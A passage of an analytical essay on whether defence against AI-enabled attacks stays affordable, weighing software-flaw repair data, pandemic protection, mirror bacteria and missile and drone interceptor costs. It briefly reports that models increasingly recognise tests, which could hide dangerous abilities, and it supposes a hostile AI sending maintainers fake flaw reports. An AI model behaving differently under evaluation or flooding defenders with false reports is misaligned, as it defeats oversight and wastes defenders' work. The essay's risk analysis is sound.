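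Better detection can also push attackers towards attacks that defenders cannot detect. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable attacks. Suppose the two are equally rewarding at first, and quadrupling the effort put into either doubles its reward. If better detection cuts the reward from detectable attacks by 63 per cent, their formula implies that total harm falls by about 25 per cent but harm from undetectable attacks rises by about 33 per cent. For a defender worried mainly about an undetectable catastrophe, better detection would have made things worse. This would not follow if better detection made the attacker reduce its total effort or give up.

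Hardening may discourage attackers as well as stop them. When Nagaraj and Lee let an attacker choose how much to invest in its own capability, each unit of hardening reduces the harm both by blocking attacks and by making that investment less rewarding. The deterrence works only against an attacker that weighs costs and benefits, and the same is true of Buterin's hope that a partly effective defence would deter an AI.

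Another calculation models a race in which attackers open new weak points as their capability grows, while the defender closes weak points at a steady rate. The outcome depends on where both sides start. With the model's illustrative numbers, a defender who has done no hardening can contain an attacker whose capability starts below about 0.12 units. Above that level, the attacker opens weak points faster than the defender can close them, and the danger grows without limit.

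Nagaraj and Lee's equations can be used to calculate how much extra effort a delay would require, though Nagaraj and Lee do not do this themselves. A defender who starts when the attacker's capability is 0.10 wins the race. If the rates are yearly and the defender waits one year, the attacker's capability reaches about 0.15, and the defender needs about 11 per cent more effort every year to win. A delay of five years would require nearly three times the original effort. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for real attackers, and Nagaraj and Lee say that the most important unknown is how fast AI is increasing attackers' capability.

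## What software security shows

Computer security researchers have started to measure how fast AI is improving attackers' abilities. They can also count the flaws that defenders repair and measure some of the repair costs. Repairing a flaw before anyone attacks is passive defence, so these figures are some of the best evidence on whether passive defence stays affordable.

### A contest with planted flaws

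In August 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, mostly modelled on past programming mistakes. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems scored points for proving that a flaw existed, repairing it, or judging whether a report of a flaw was correct, with more points for faster work.

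Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. The systems submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and offered repairs for 11.

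DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including a correct judgement of someone else's report. It puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, which comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams repaired. A single system might spend less per flaw, since several teams often repaired the same one. But the $359,000 leaves out two years of salaries and $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

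Software repairs can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two AI programming agents the same 63 flaws, along with proof of where each program went wrong. One agent produced repairs for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. The other agent's repairs passed the checks for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26. Some repairs hid the symptom and left the flaw in place, and one made an image program show the wrong colours along edges.

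The two agents used about $341 of language-model time, and checking their work took two weeks of human labour. At $60 an hour, that labour would have cost about $4,800, or 14 times as much as the models. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than the early-2025 model the agents used, but this still has to be established.

Zhang and colleagues also found that one basic, well-known technique could detect about half of the planted flaws. The top team won largely because its system kept running after several rivals' systems had stopped. So even with full automation, much of the difficulty was ordinary engineering. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists later tried their systems on working software and had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

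### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of repairs

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not yet think was safe to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

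Anthropic has also been searching open-source software itself. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gave these totals on 2 November:

| What happened | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
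| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

(The firms had not checked 3,225 of the reports, which Anthropic sent directly to maintainers.)

Only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws had a known repair. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. But even if maintainers made all 629 repairs in the seven months after Glasswing began, they would need about four more years at the same rate to deal with the rest. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

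Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. He compares this with all 37,966 candidates and calls it a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The ledger may also be missing some repairs, since Garrity himself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

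His doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of reviewed flaws as real, but that figure includes some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers will never think worth fixing. If many of the candidates are trivial, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but somebody has to read each report to find out.

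Outsiders can't yet settle this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its data without seeing the details. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would put them at risk. Both points are reasonable, so independent evidence will always arrive late.

Repair goes faster when the people who receive the report own the code and want it fixed. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to fix over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from OpenAI's Codex Security tool as fixed. Both figures come from the companies that sell the products, and a "finding" may be minor.

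TechSpot (2026) reports that developers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. The figure had been about 500 for several years. A large project can evidently repair flaws several times faster when it has to, but a program with one unpaid maintainer probably can't.

### What an attacker gets for the same budget

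A model that finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker at the same price. In October 2026, OpenAI spent about $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel with an unreleased model and produced 948 working exploits, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. That is about $1,279 each, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that a well-known hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. During the ten days of the search, other contributors repaired more than 100 kernel flaws of the same kind. At 100 every ten days, 948 repairs would take about three months.

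The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how fast such skills are growing. It gives models self-contained security tasks and compares the tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies that the length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since done considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

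AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, so the results reflect cost as well as skill. If the price per token stayed constant, the amount of expert work a given sum could buy doubled every 4.7 months. But newer models may cost more per token, and the limit makes all the models look weaker than they are. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the latest models completed nearly all of those, so the test can no longer measure these models well.

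None of this shows that the cost of attack is falling faster than the cost of defence. Using results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, AISI calculates that the length of general programming tasks AI can complete has been doubling every 4.2 months. Writing a repair is a programming task, so on these figures AI has been improving at skills defenders need about as quickly as at skills attackers need. The difference is that defenders must then deliver the repair.

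AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May, a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten.

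With a success rate of three in ten, an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But the simulated networks were small, the model started with access to them, and nobody was defending them. On a real network, any failed attempt might have alerted the security staff, who could have shut the intruder out before the next one. The results therefore show what a model can do when the passive defences meant to keep it out have failed and there is no active defence. They don't measure how often it would get in, or how long it would last against people trying to stop it. AISI acknowledges this and plans to add active defences to its tests.

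### Repairs that arrive late

An attacker's chances depend heavily on the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, distinguishes "leading-edge" organisations from "trailing-edge" ones. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, employ strong security teams and can change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone think most companies are closer to trailing-edge. Besides the low share of British businesses that aim to install updates within two weeks, the paper cites a government finding that only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

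Murphy and Stone argue that such neglect may have made financial sense until now. There were too few skilled attackers to target every vulnerable company, and the risk of arrest deterred some of them, so a small manufacturer could reasonably bet that nobody would attack it.

AI could make that bet a bad one even if nothing changes at the manufacturer. Suppose breaking in takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $2,000 on average, so no attacker who wants money will try. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on thousands of similar companies. Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to exploit newly discovered flaws sooner, so a company that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow.

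When DARPA announced its winners, an official from the US government's health research agency said that repairing a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If writing the repair took two weeks of those 491 days, cutting that to 45 minutes would shorten the total by only about 3 per cent.

A recent flaw in Linux shows that some of the delay in protecting systems comes after a repair is released. A researcher at Anthropic reported the flaw, and the repair changed four lines of code. Linux developers released it in mid-October 2026, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, were still working on it for their own versions. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had already seen what looked like attackers searching the internet for vulnerable servers. As of early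 November Hackaday had seen no mass attack. In the meantime, administrators who knew about the flaw could protect their systems by turning off a feature that many of them didn't need.

Old software makes the delays longer. In October 2026 IBM and Red Hat announced that they had repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used code libraries. In Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson says finding the flaws is "only half the battle" and the real work is adapting each repair to the older versions companies still run. Paying customers receive the adapted repairs. Everyone else has to wait for the public release and may then have to upgrade to a newer version to use the repairs.

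There is little sign so far that attackers are overwhelming these slow defenders with flaws AI has uncovered. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he traced to Anthropic. This may be because reporting flaws privately is working, or because attackers already have enough old flaws to exploit. His count also leaves out flaws that attackers find with their own models and keep secret.

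### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders time by letting them use the strongest models first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has several levels of access, and only verified defenders can use its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI expanded the programme in June, concentrating on automating repairs because it believes that fixing flaws has become harder than finding them (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*).

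These programmes combine passive defence with prevention, because they help some people repair software while denying the same tool to potential attackers. Two hundred organisations is a tiny number, but if one of them makes a browser or an operating system, its repairs may protect millions of customers. Those repairs won't protect a water company whose main weakness is a control system that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago.

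To reach more of these defenders, OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised AI access over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure and others. That is about 1 per cent of what the world would spend on computer security in six months at the 2025 rate of $213 billion a year cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. The subsidy also doesn't supply the staff to test a repair or the permission to switch off a pumping station to install it.

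The head start may not last long enough. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between the leading models and those that anyone can download. A hospital that takes about 16 months (491 days) to repair a flaw would still be exposed when downloadable models caught up. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has already helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot. Defenders used it in that case, but Z.ai can't control who else uses it.

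### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification might avoid some of this work. Programmers write down precisely what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. Testing only shows that a program behaved correctly in the cases tested. If AI made these proofs easy to produce, developers could rule out whole classes of flaws before releasing a program, and defenders would no longer have to race attackers to find them.

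A proof shows only that a program matches its description. The AI agent that spoiled the colours in the image program passed its tests because none of them covered the colours at the edges. A proof could have missed the same mistake if nobody had specified what those colours should be. Writing a complete description is especially hard for an old program whose authors have left and whose users depend on its quirks. Proving a company's software correct also wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

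Murphy and Stone accept that AI may make formal verification practical for some well-equipped companies. They don't think it will help most organisations soon, because a company that takes months to install a patch is unlikely to replace its old systems with verified ones. It would have to pay for the change and keep the business running during the switch. Verification could greatly lower the long-run cost of defence but do little for a factory that plans to use its current software until 2040.

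### Unable to pay, or unwilling

The cost of finding flaws is clearly falling for both attackers and defenders. Writing repairs is also getting cheaper, at least for organisations that control their own code and have people to check the results. There is no comparable evidence that it is getting cheaper to test repairs, adapt them to old systems and install them everywhere. This is a serious problem for Richard Socher's argument, which assumes that the cost of dealing with each weak point is mostly the cost of intelligence.

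Once defenders know about an ordinary flaw, they can usually repair it, sometimes with four lines of code, so the evidence doesn't show that defence is impossible at any price. Nor does it show that the cost rises without limit as attackers improve. Linux developers have quadrupled their repairs per release, but nobody knows yet whether they are running out of flaws to fix or new code is adding more. None of these studies measures how likely a breach remains after a given amount of spending, so they don't establish what it would cost to bring the risk close to zero.

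The evidence best fits the fourth sense of "unbounded", in which protection has a finite cost but a society can't pay it in time. Volunteers can check only so many reports in a week, and hospitals need time to test patches before installing them. Extra money would help with both, though not immediately.

But many organisations that protect themselves late could afford to do better now. Two-factor authentication is cheap, yet most British businesses in the government survey hadn't adopted it. One reason, according to Murphy and Stone, is that a company often doesn't pay for the harm to its customers when somebody steals their data, so it spends less on security than those customers would want. Rules that make companies protect themselves might remove that incentive, but cheaper AI won't.

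Anthropic's dashboard also counts flaws without measuring the damage they could do. A neglected flaw in a photo editor adds as much to the total as one in software that controls a power station. A country could leave thousands of flaws in software like photo editors unrepaired without risking a catastrophe, provided it had found the flaws in the power station's software and kept a way to run the station by hand.

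## What pandemic protection and missile defence show

Anyone can copy a software fix for almost nothing, but somebody has to make and deploy every mask, air filter and missile interceptor. The prices governments have put on protection against pandemics and missiles give a rough idea of what physical defence costs. Missile interceptors are active defence, but the long argument over their price produced a simple test that people can also apply to passive defence.

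### Any germ, or one germ

Most vaccines and drugs work against one germ or a few close relatives, and scientists have to identify the germ before they can make one. Vitalik Buterin's plan is attractive partly because masks, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light work against almost any airborne germ, including one that nobody has seen before.

Broad protection can also allow more time to develop a vaccine. Suppose 100 people have a new virus when scientists identify it, and the number doubles every week. After 100 days there would be about two million cases. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every four weeks, there would be about 1,200.

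Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days and asked donors for $3.5 billion to pay for its work from 2022 to 2026. In 2021 the White House proposed a broader American programme with the same 100-day goal. It would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines.

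These sums are small compared with the cost of a pandemic. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost output, deaths and lasting illness. The White House programme would have cost about 0.4 per cent of that, but Congress never funded it in full.

Equipping workers and buildings would probably cost more than developing vaccines, because there are so many buildings. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an optimistic blog post, recommends masks, filters, ultraviolet light and fast vaccines in the hope that they can "all but eliminate pandemics", but gives no prices. As a rough illustration, a $40 reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. Cleaning the air in America's roughly 100 billion square feet of commercial floor space,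 at $1 per square foot, would cost another $100 billion.

The $40 and $1 prices are assumptions, and the total leaves out homes, electricity and replacement filters. But even at ten times those prices, the total would be about $1 trillion, or one-sixteenth of Cutler and Summers's figure.

The country would have to pay for the equipment whether or not another pandemic came. If the equipment lasted 20 years, and there was a one-in-five chance of another pandemic as costly as Covid-19 in that time, the expected loss would be $3.2 trillion. Equipment costing $102 billion would then pay for itself if it prevented about 3 per cent of that loss.

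A much deadlier disease would require better protection. Power-station workers would have to trust their respirators enough to keep coming to work, so the respirators would have to fit well and enough of them would have to be stored in the right places beforehand. That protection could cost well over $2 billion, but the cost would still be bounded.

### How much AI helps an attacker

AI could make protection more expensive by helping more people produce dangerous germs, but there is little evidence on how much it helps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

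When a test can't rule out a danger, the model may be dangerous or the test may be too weak to tell. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may commit them to measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

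These tests also measure only the attacker's side. The cost ratio depends on how much AI speeds up outbreak detection and vaccine development, and on how quickly clinics can deliver the vaccines. Uncertainty about all this is a reason to prefer air filters to a stockpile of drugs against one expected weapon, since the filters would be useful in a natural pandemic even if AI gave terrorists little help.

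### Mirror bacteria

Filters and vaccines might not be enough against mirror bacteria, the hypothetical organisms that worry Aaron Scher and Ryan Greenblatt. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that countermeasures would probably be inadequate. They advised against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

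Their reasoning starts from the shape of molecules. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left- or right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might all fail to respond properly to a mirror-image bacterium, built from the opposite forms. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it, and many existing antibiotics wouldn't work.

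People might be able to protect themselves for a while with filtered air and new drugs. But they would still need crops, and nobody can fit air filters to a forest or treat every wild animal. The defender would have to protect farms and ecosystems as well as people, which an ordinary pandemic does not require. This is one of the clearest candidates for a danger against which defence is either impossible or far too expensive for any society.

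The judgement is still an inference from what biologists know about ordinary cells, since nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade and a lot of money. They advise against doing so, although it would be the obvious way to check how dangerous one would be.

Several of the scientists had once hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work. In 2025, participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester discussed which research should stop. Deciding what to do about the earlier steps is harder, because mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines that the body breaks down slowly. Scientists would give up little by agreeing not to build the organism itself while nobody can build it.

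### Paul Nitze's test

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed building the shield only if it was effective, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin". Costlow (2022), in *Vulnerability is No Virtue and Defense is No Vice*, explains that under the third condition, extra defence had to be cheap enough that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to build more missiles to overcome it. In 1986 Nitze clarified that the attacker's cost included countermeasures as well as missiles.

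In other words, the cost ratio for the next addition to the defence must be below 1. Nitze thought American technology could not yet meet this condition, although he hoped for a breakthrough.

In an example with invented prices, another warhead costs the attacker $10 million, including its share of the missile that carries it, and an interceptor costs the defender $20 million and hits half the time. If the interceptors miss independently of one another, four would stop the warhead about 94 per cent of the time. They would cost $80 million, so the cost ratio is 8. Stopping the warhead 99.9 per cent of the time would take ten interceptors and raise the ratio to 20.

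Suppose the attacker can add a decoy, such as a balloon that looks like a warhead, for $500,000. A defender who can't tell the difference has to fire four interceptors at the decoy too, and the ratio is 160. If better sensors could pick out nine decoys in ten, the defender would spend $8 million per decoy on average and the ratio would fall to 16. Cutting the price of an interceptor to $2 million would bring the ratio against warheads to 0.8, which passes Nitze's test, but without the better sensors the ratio against decoys would still be 16.

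Costlow, who wants the United States to expand its missile defences, points out that decoys also have drawbacks for the attacker. The atmosphere slows light objects more than heavy ones, so defenders can tell a balloon from a warhead as they come down. A heavier and more convincing decoy takes up room on the missile. If it took the place of a warhead, it would cost the attacker about as much and do far less damage. An attacker may also need different decoys for each stage of the flight.

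### What Golden Dome might cost

The United States is again planning a national missile shield, called Golden Dome, which President Trump said in May 2025 would cost $175 billion. The official figure has since risen to $185 billion, and the completion date has slipped by seven years to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system broadly like the one Trump ordered at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

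About 60 per cent of that would pay for interceptors in space, which would hit missiles shortly after launch, before they could release decoys. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* explains the budget office's reasoning. An interceptor would have three to five minutes to reach a rising missile, so it would need to be in a low orbit and already close by. But satellites in low orbits can't stay above one place. The country would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to keep 20 within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles.

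Thin air at that height would also drag the satellites down in about five years, so the United States would need about 30,000 of them over 20 years, at an average of $22 million each. The whole space layer would cost $743 billion. Cheaper rockets would hardly reduce that, because the budget office already assumes very low launch prices, and launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

That comes to about $74 billion for each missile the space layer could engage at once. If the layer had to grow in proportion, an enemy who added an eleventh missile to the salvo for, say, $100 million would force the United States to spend more than 700 times as much. The ratio would be lower if the enemy launched its missiles at different times, because the same constellation could then engage more of them. The ground-based layers might also stop missiles that got past the space layer. Even so, the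 budget office thinks Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

The Pentagon rejects the comparison. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's David Mosher told senators in September that his office had priced a notional system and had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's system, because its details are secret. The official figure may cover fewer years or leave out spending from other budgets.

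It may also buy much less protection. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first phase would deter a surprise attack on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. Guetlein has acknowledged that the space interceptors won't be launched unless they are affordable and can be built in large numbers, according to UNN's *Trump's "Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet*. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the missile-defence analyst Thomas Karako says no air defence can protect the entire country all the time, so the government would rank the most important places. The two prices differ partly because they cover different objectives.

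### Drones and cheaper interceptors

Missile defence has looked expensive since the 1960s, but the cost of shooting down drones has fallen very quickly. The Shahed drones that Russia uses to attack Ukraine cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*. The table compares the prices of several interceptors with a $35,000 Shahed, on the generous assumption that every shot hits. The price of the Sting comes from Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* and the others from Gulf News' *Iran war's new defence lesson*.

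| Interceptor | Approximate price | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3, fired by the Patriot system | $4 million | 114 |
| Lockheed Martin's planned cheaper missile | $2 million | 57 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | 3.6 |
| Guardian drone | $5,000 | 0.14 |
| Sting drone | $2,500 | 0.07 |

Defenders went from failing Nitze's test by a factor of about 100 to passing it easily, because they stopped shooting at drones with weapons designed for harder targets. Guardians can't stop ballistic missiles, but using them against drones saves the Patriot missiles for targets that nothing else can hit.

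The price of one interceptor is still only part of the cost. Delo.ua says a fair account has to include misses and a share of the radars, training and round-the-clock crews. If a unit fires 200 interceptors at $10,000 each and brings down 100 drones, each success costs $20,000 before counting the radars, training and crews.

Russia has also responded by adding jet engines to its drones, which leaves less time to find and hit them. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones. On the night before 10 November, 96 of the 162 drones Russia launched were jet-powered. At October's rates, about 33 of those 96 would have got through, compared with about 11 if they had been ordinary Shaheds. Ukraine is now paying for new radars and small missiles to stop the jet-powered drones. So the cost ratio can shift back in the attacker's favour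 within months.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a more complete defence, with radars, jammers and interceptors, would cost $74 million for one military base five miles square, plus $5 million a year for support. The cost rises in proportion to the number of bases, so equipping all 824 US military installations would cost about $61 billion. The equipment might need replacing every four or five years, and a large enough attack could still overwhelm it.

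The same study covers passive defence. A mesh cage over a hangar or bunker costs less than $400,000, so the price of equipping one base would buy at least 185 of them. A cage can't cover a whole base, and a coordinated swarm could break through it. But like an air filter, it can work against different forms of a threat. It gets in the way of a drone however the drone is steered, while jamming works only on drones that depend on a radio link. Some drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable or steer themselves.

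### The damage a defence prevents

Costlow objects that Nitze's test ignores the value of what the defence protects. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads headed for major cities, he argues, nobody sensible would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. He also thinks people apply the test unfairly. An American aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and an enemy could presumably sink one with something far cheaper, but the navy keeps buying them.

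A rough calculation supports him. According to the blog post on defensive technologies, today's long-range interceptors cost nearly $100 million a shot and have about a 50 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each of the ten warheads would cost about $4 billion and stop more than nine of them on average, which would be well worth the money if each was heading for a city. But if the shots succeed or fail independently, there is still a 48 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through, so the defence would be a poor one if the aim was to lose no city at all.

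Damage avoided is the right measure for deciding whether to fire, but not for working out how long a government can keep firing. Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones at $35,000 each, each of which would do $10 million of damage, and the defender stops each one with a $4 million missile. The defender spends $40 billion to prevent $100 billion of damage, so every shot is worthwhile. But the attacker has spent only $350 million and can probably afford to do it again, and the defender may run out of missiles well before it runs out of money. Something like this happened early in 2026. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help.

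Nitze's test also assumes that the attacker will respond to a better defence by building more weapons. Costlow notes that to do so, an attacker would have to know the cost ratio, be able to afford the extra weapons and think them worth buying. The Soviet Union kept adding missiles after a treaty limited American defences, while Russia's arsenal shrank after the United States left the treaty.

### Applying this to attacks that use AI

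An interceptor destroys at most one missile, so the defender has to buy another for the next attack. A filter that stops one engineered virus can also stop a second, so the attacker has to pay again while the defender pays little more than the running costs. Such protection can pass Nitze's test even if installing it costs far more than making the first virus. But it passes only while the attacker uses germs that the filter catches, and mirror bacteria could bypass building ventilation by spreading through soil, crops and animals.

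Decoys are likely to matter more with AI. A hostile system could send software maintainers thousands of convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, for pennies each. In Zhang and colleagues' test of automated repairs, human checking cost about 14 times as much as the AI models, so checking a false report could cost far more than sending it. As with missiles, a cheap way of recognising fakes could save more money than a cheaper way of fixing flaws.

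Pandemic planners can also rank what to protect. A country that can't afford the best respirators for everyone can start with the people who run its hospitals, power stations and water supply, just as the Pentagon might start by defending a few cities and bases. This would keep society working but leave many other people exposed.

Some of the reassuring arguments about missile defence depend on the attacker being a state. Costlow argues that a defence able to stop 200 missiles could deter an enemy from launching more than 200, because an attack that large would invite devastating retaliation. But retaliation requires knowing who attacked. Radar shows where a missile came from, whereas a virus may spread for weeks before anyone notices it, and people may never learn who released it.

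The price of stopping a drone also took years to fall. Ukraine began in 2022 with anti-aircraft missiles that cost around $1 million each, and in 2025 it was buying $2,500 interceptors. It survived thousands of attacks and could learn from them. Defenders facing a fast-spreading engineered disease might have to lower the price of their equipment, manufacture it and install it before the first attack.

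## How much to spend when everything could be lost

The prices of masks, filters and interceptors show what defence costs, but not what it is worth. A parachute costs a few thousand dollars, but someone about to fall out of an aeroplane would give everything he owned for one. Economists have several models for deciding how much to spend on protection against a very large loss. Most of them are about what that protection is worth, and only one comes close to the claim that its cost exceeds any budget.

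### A company that expects a break-in

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider how much a company should spend on protecting its data. The company should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb conclude that it should spend only a small fraction of the expected loss, and for common kinds of protection never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Active Cyber (2026), a trade website, describes this limit as a widely applied benchmark.

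A simple case shows where the figure comes from. Suppose every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a break-in by the same small fraction, and the first dollar prevents *m* dollars of expected loss. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then:

ln(*m*) ÷ *m*

If *m* is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. The share peaks at 37 per cent when *m* is about 2.7 and falls to about 5 per cent when *m* is 100. Spending is low when protection works badly, because it isn't worth buying, and also when it works very well, because a little is enough.

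If a company has a 10 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost it $10 million, its expected loss is $1 million, and under the rule it should spend at most about $370,000 on prevention. Spending that much would still leave a 3.7 per cent chance of a break-in, because the rule limits spending to what is worthwhile and doesn't ensure safety.

The 37 per cent limit depends on how protection works. Later researchers relaxed one of the model's conditions and found that the best spending could rise to 100 per cent of the expected loss. This can happen when protection is all-or-nothing. If a company can eliminate a $1 million expected loss by replacing its payment system for $950,000, and replacing only half the system would not help, it should spend the $950,000.

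When the loss is extinction, a limit of 37 per cent of the expected loss still allows very high spending. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a 1 per cent chance of death is an expected loss of $100,000 per person. The limit is then $37,000 each, or more than 40 per cent of a year's GDP per person. If someone regards extinction as an infinite loss, there is no limit.

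But the best amount to spend can grow much more slowly than the loss. Suppose the company spending $370,000 stood to lose $10 billion instead of $10 million, and its protection worked equally well. It should then spend about $2.9 million, which is only about eight times as much for a loss a thousand times larger. The extra spending would achieve much less if no amount of protection could reduce the chance of a break-in below, say, 1 per cent.

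The rule also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. That may suit a company with many small risks or good insurance, but humanity can go extinct only once, so it can't average out that loss. A company can also accept some losses. Gordon and Loeb point out that it should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable data, but that advice is much harder to follow if the most vulnerable thing is the food supply.

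### When protection seems to be worth any price

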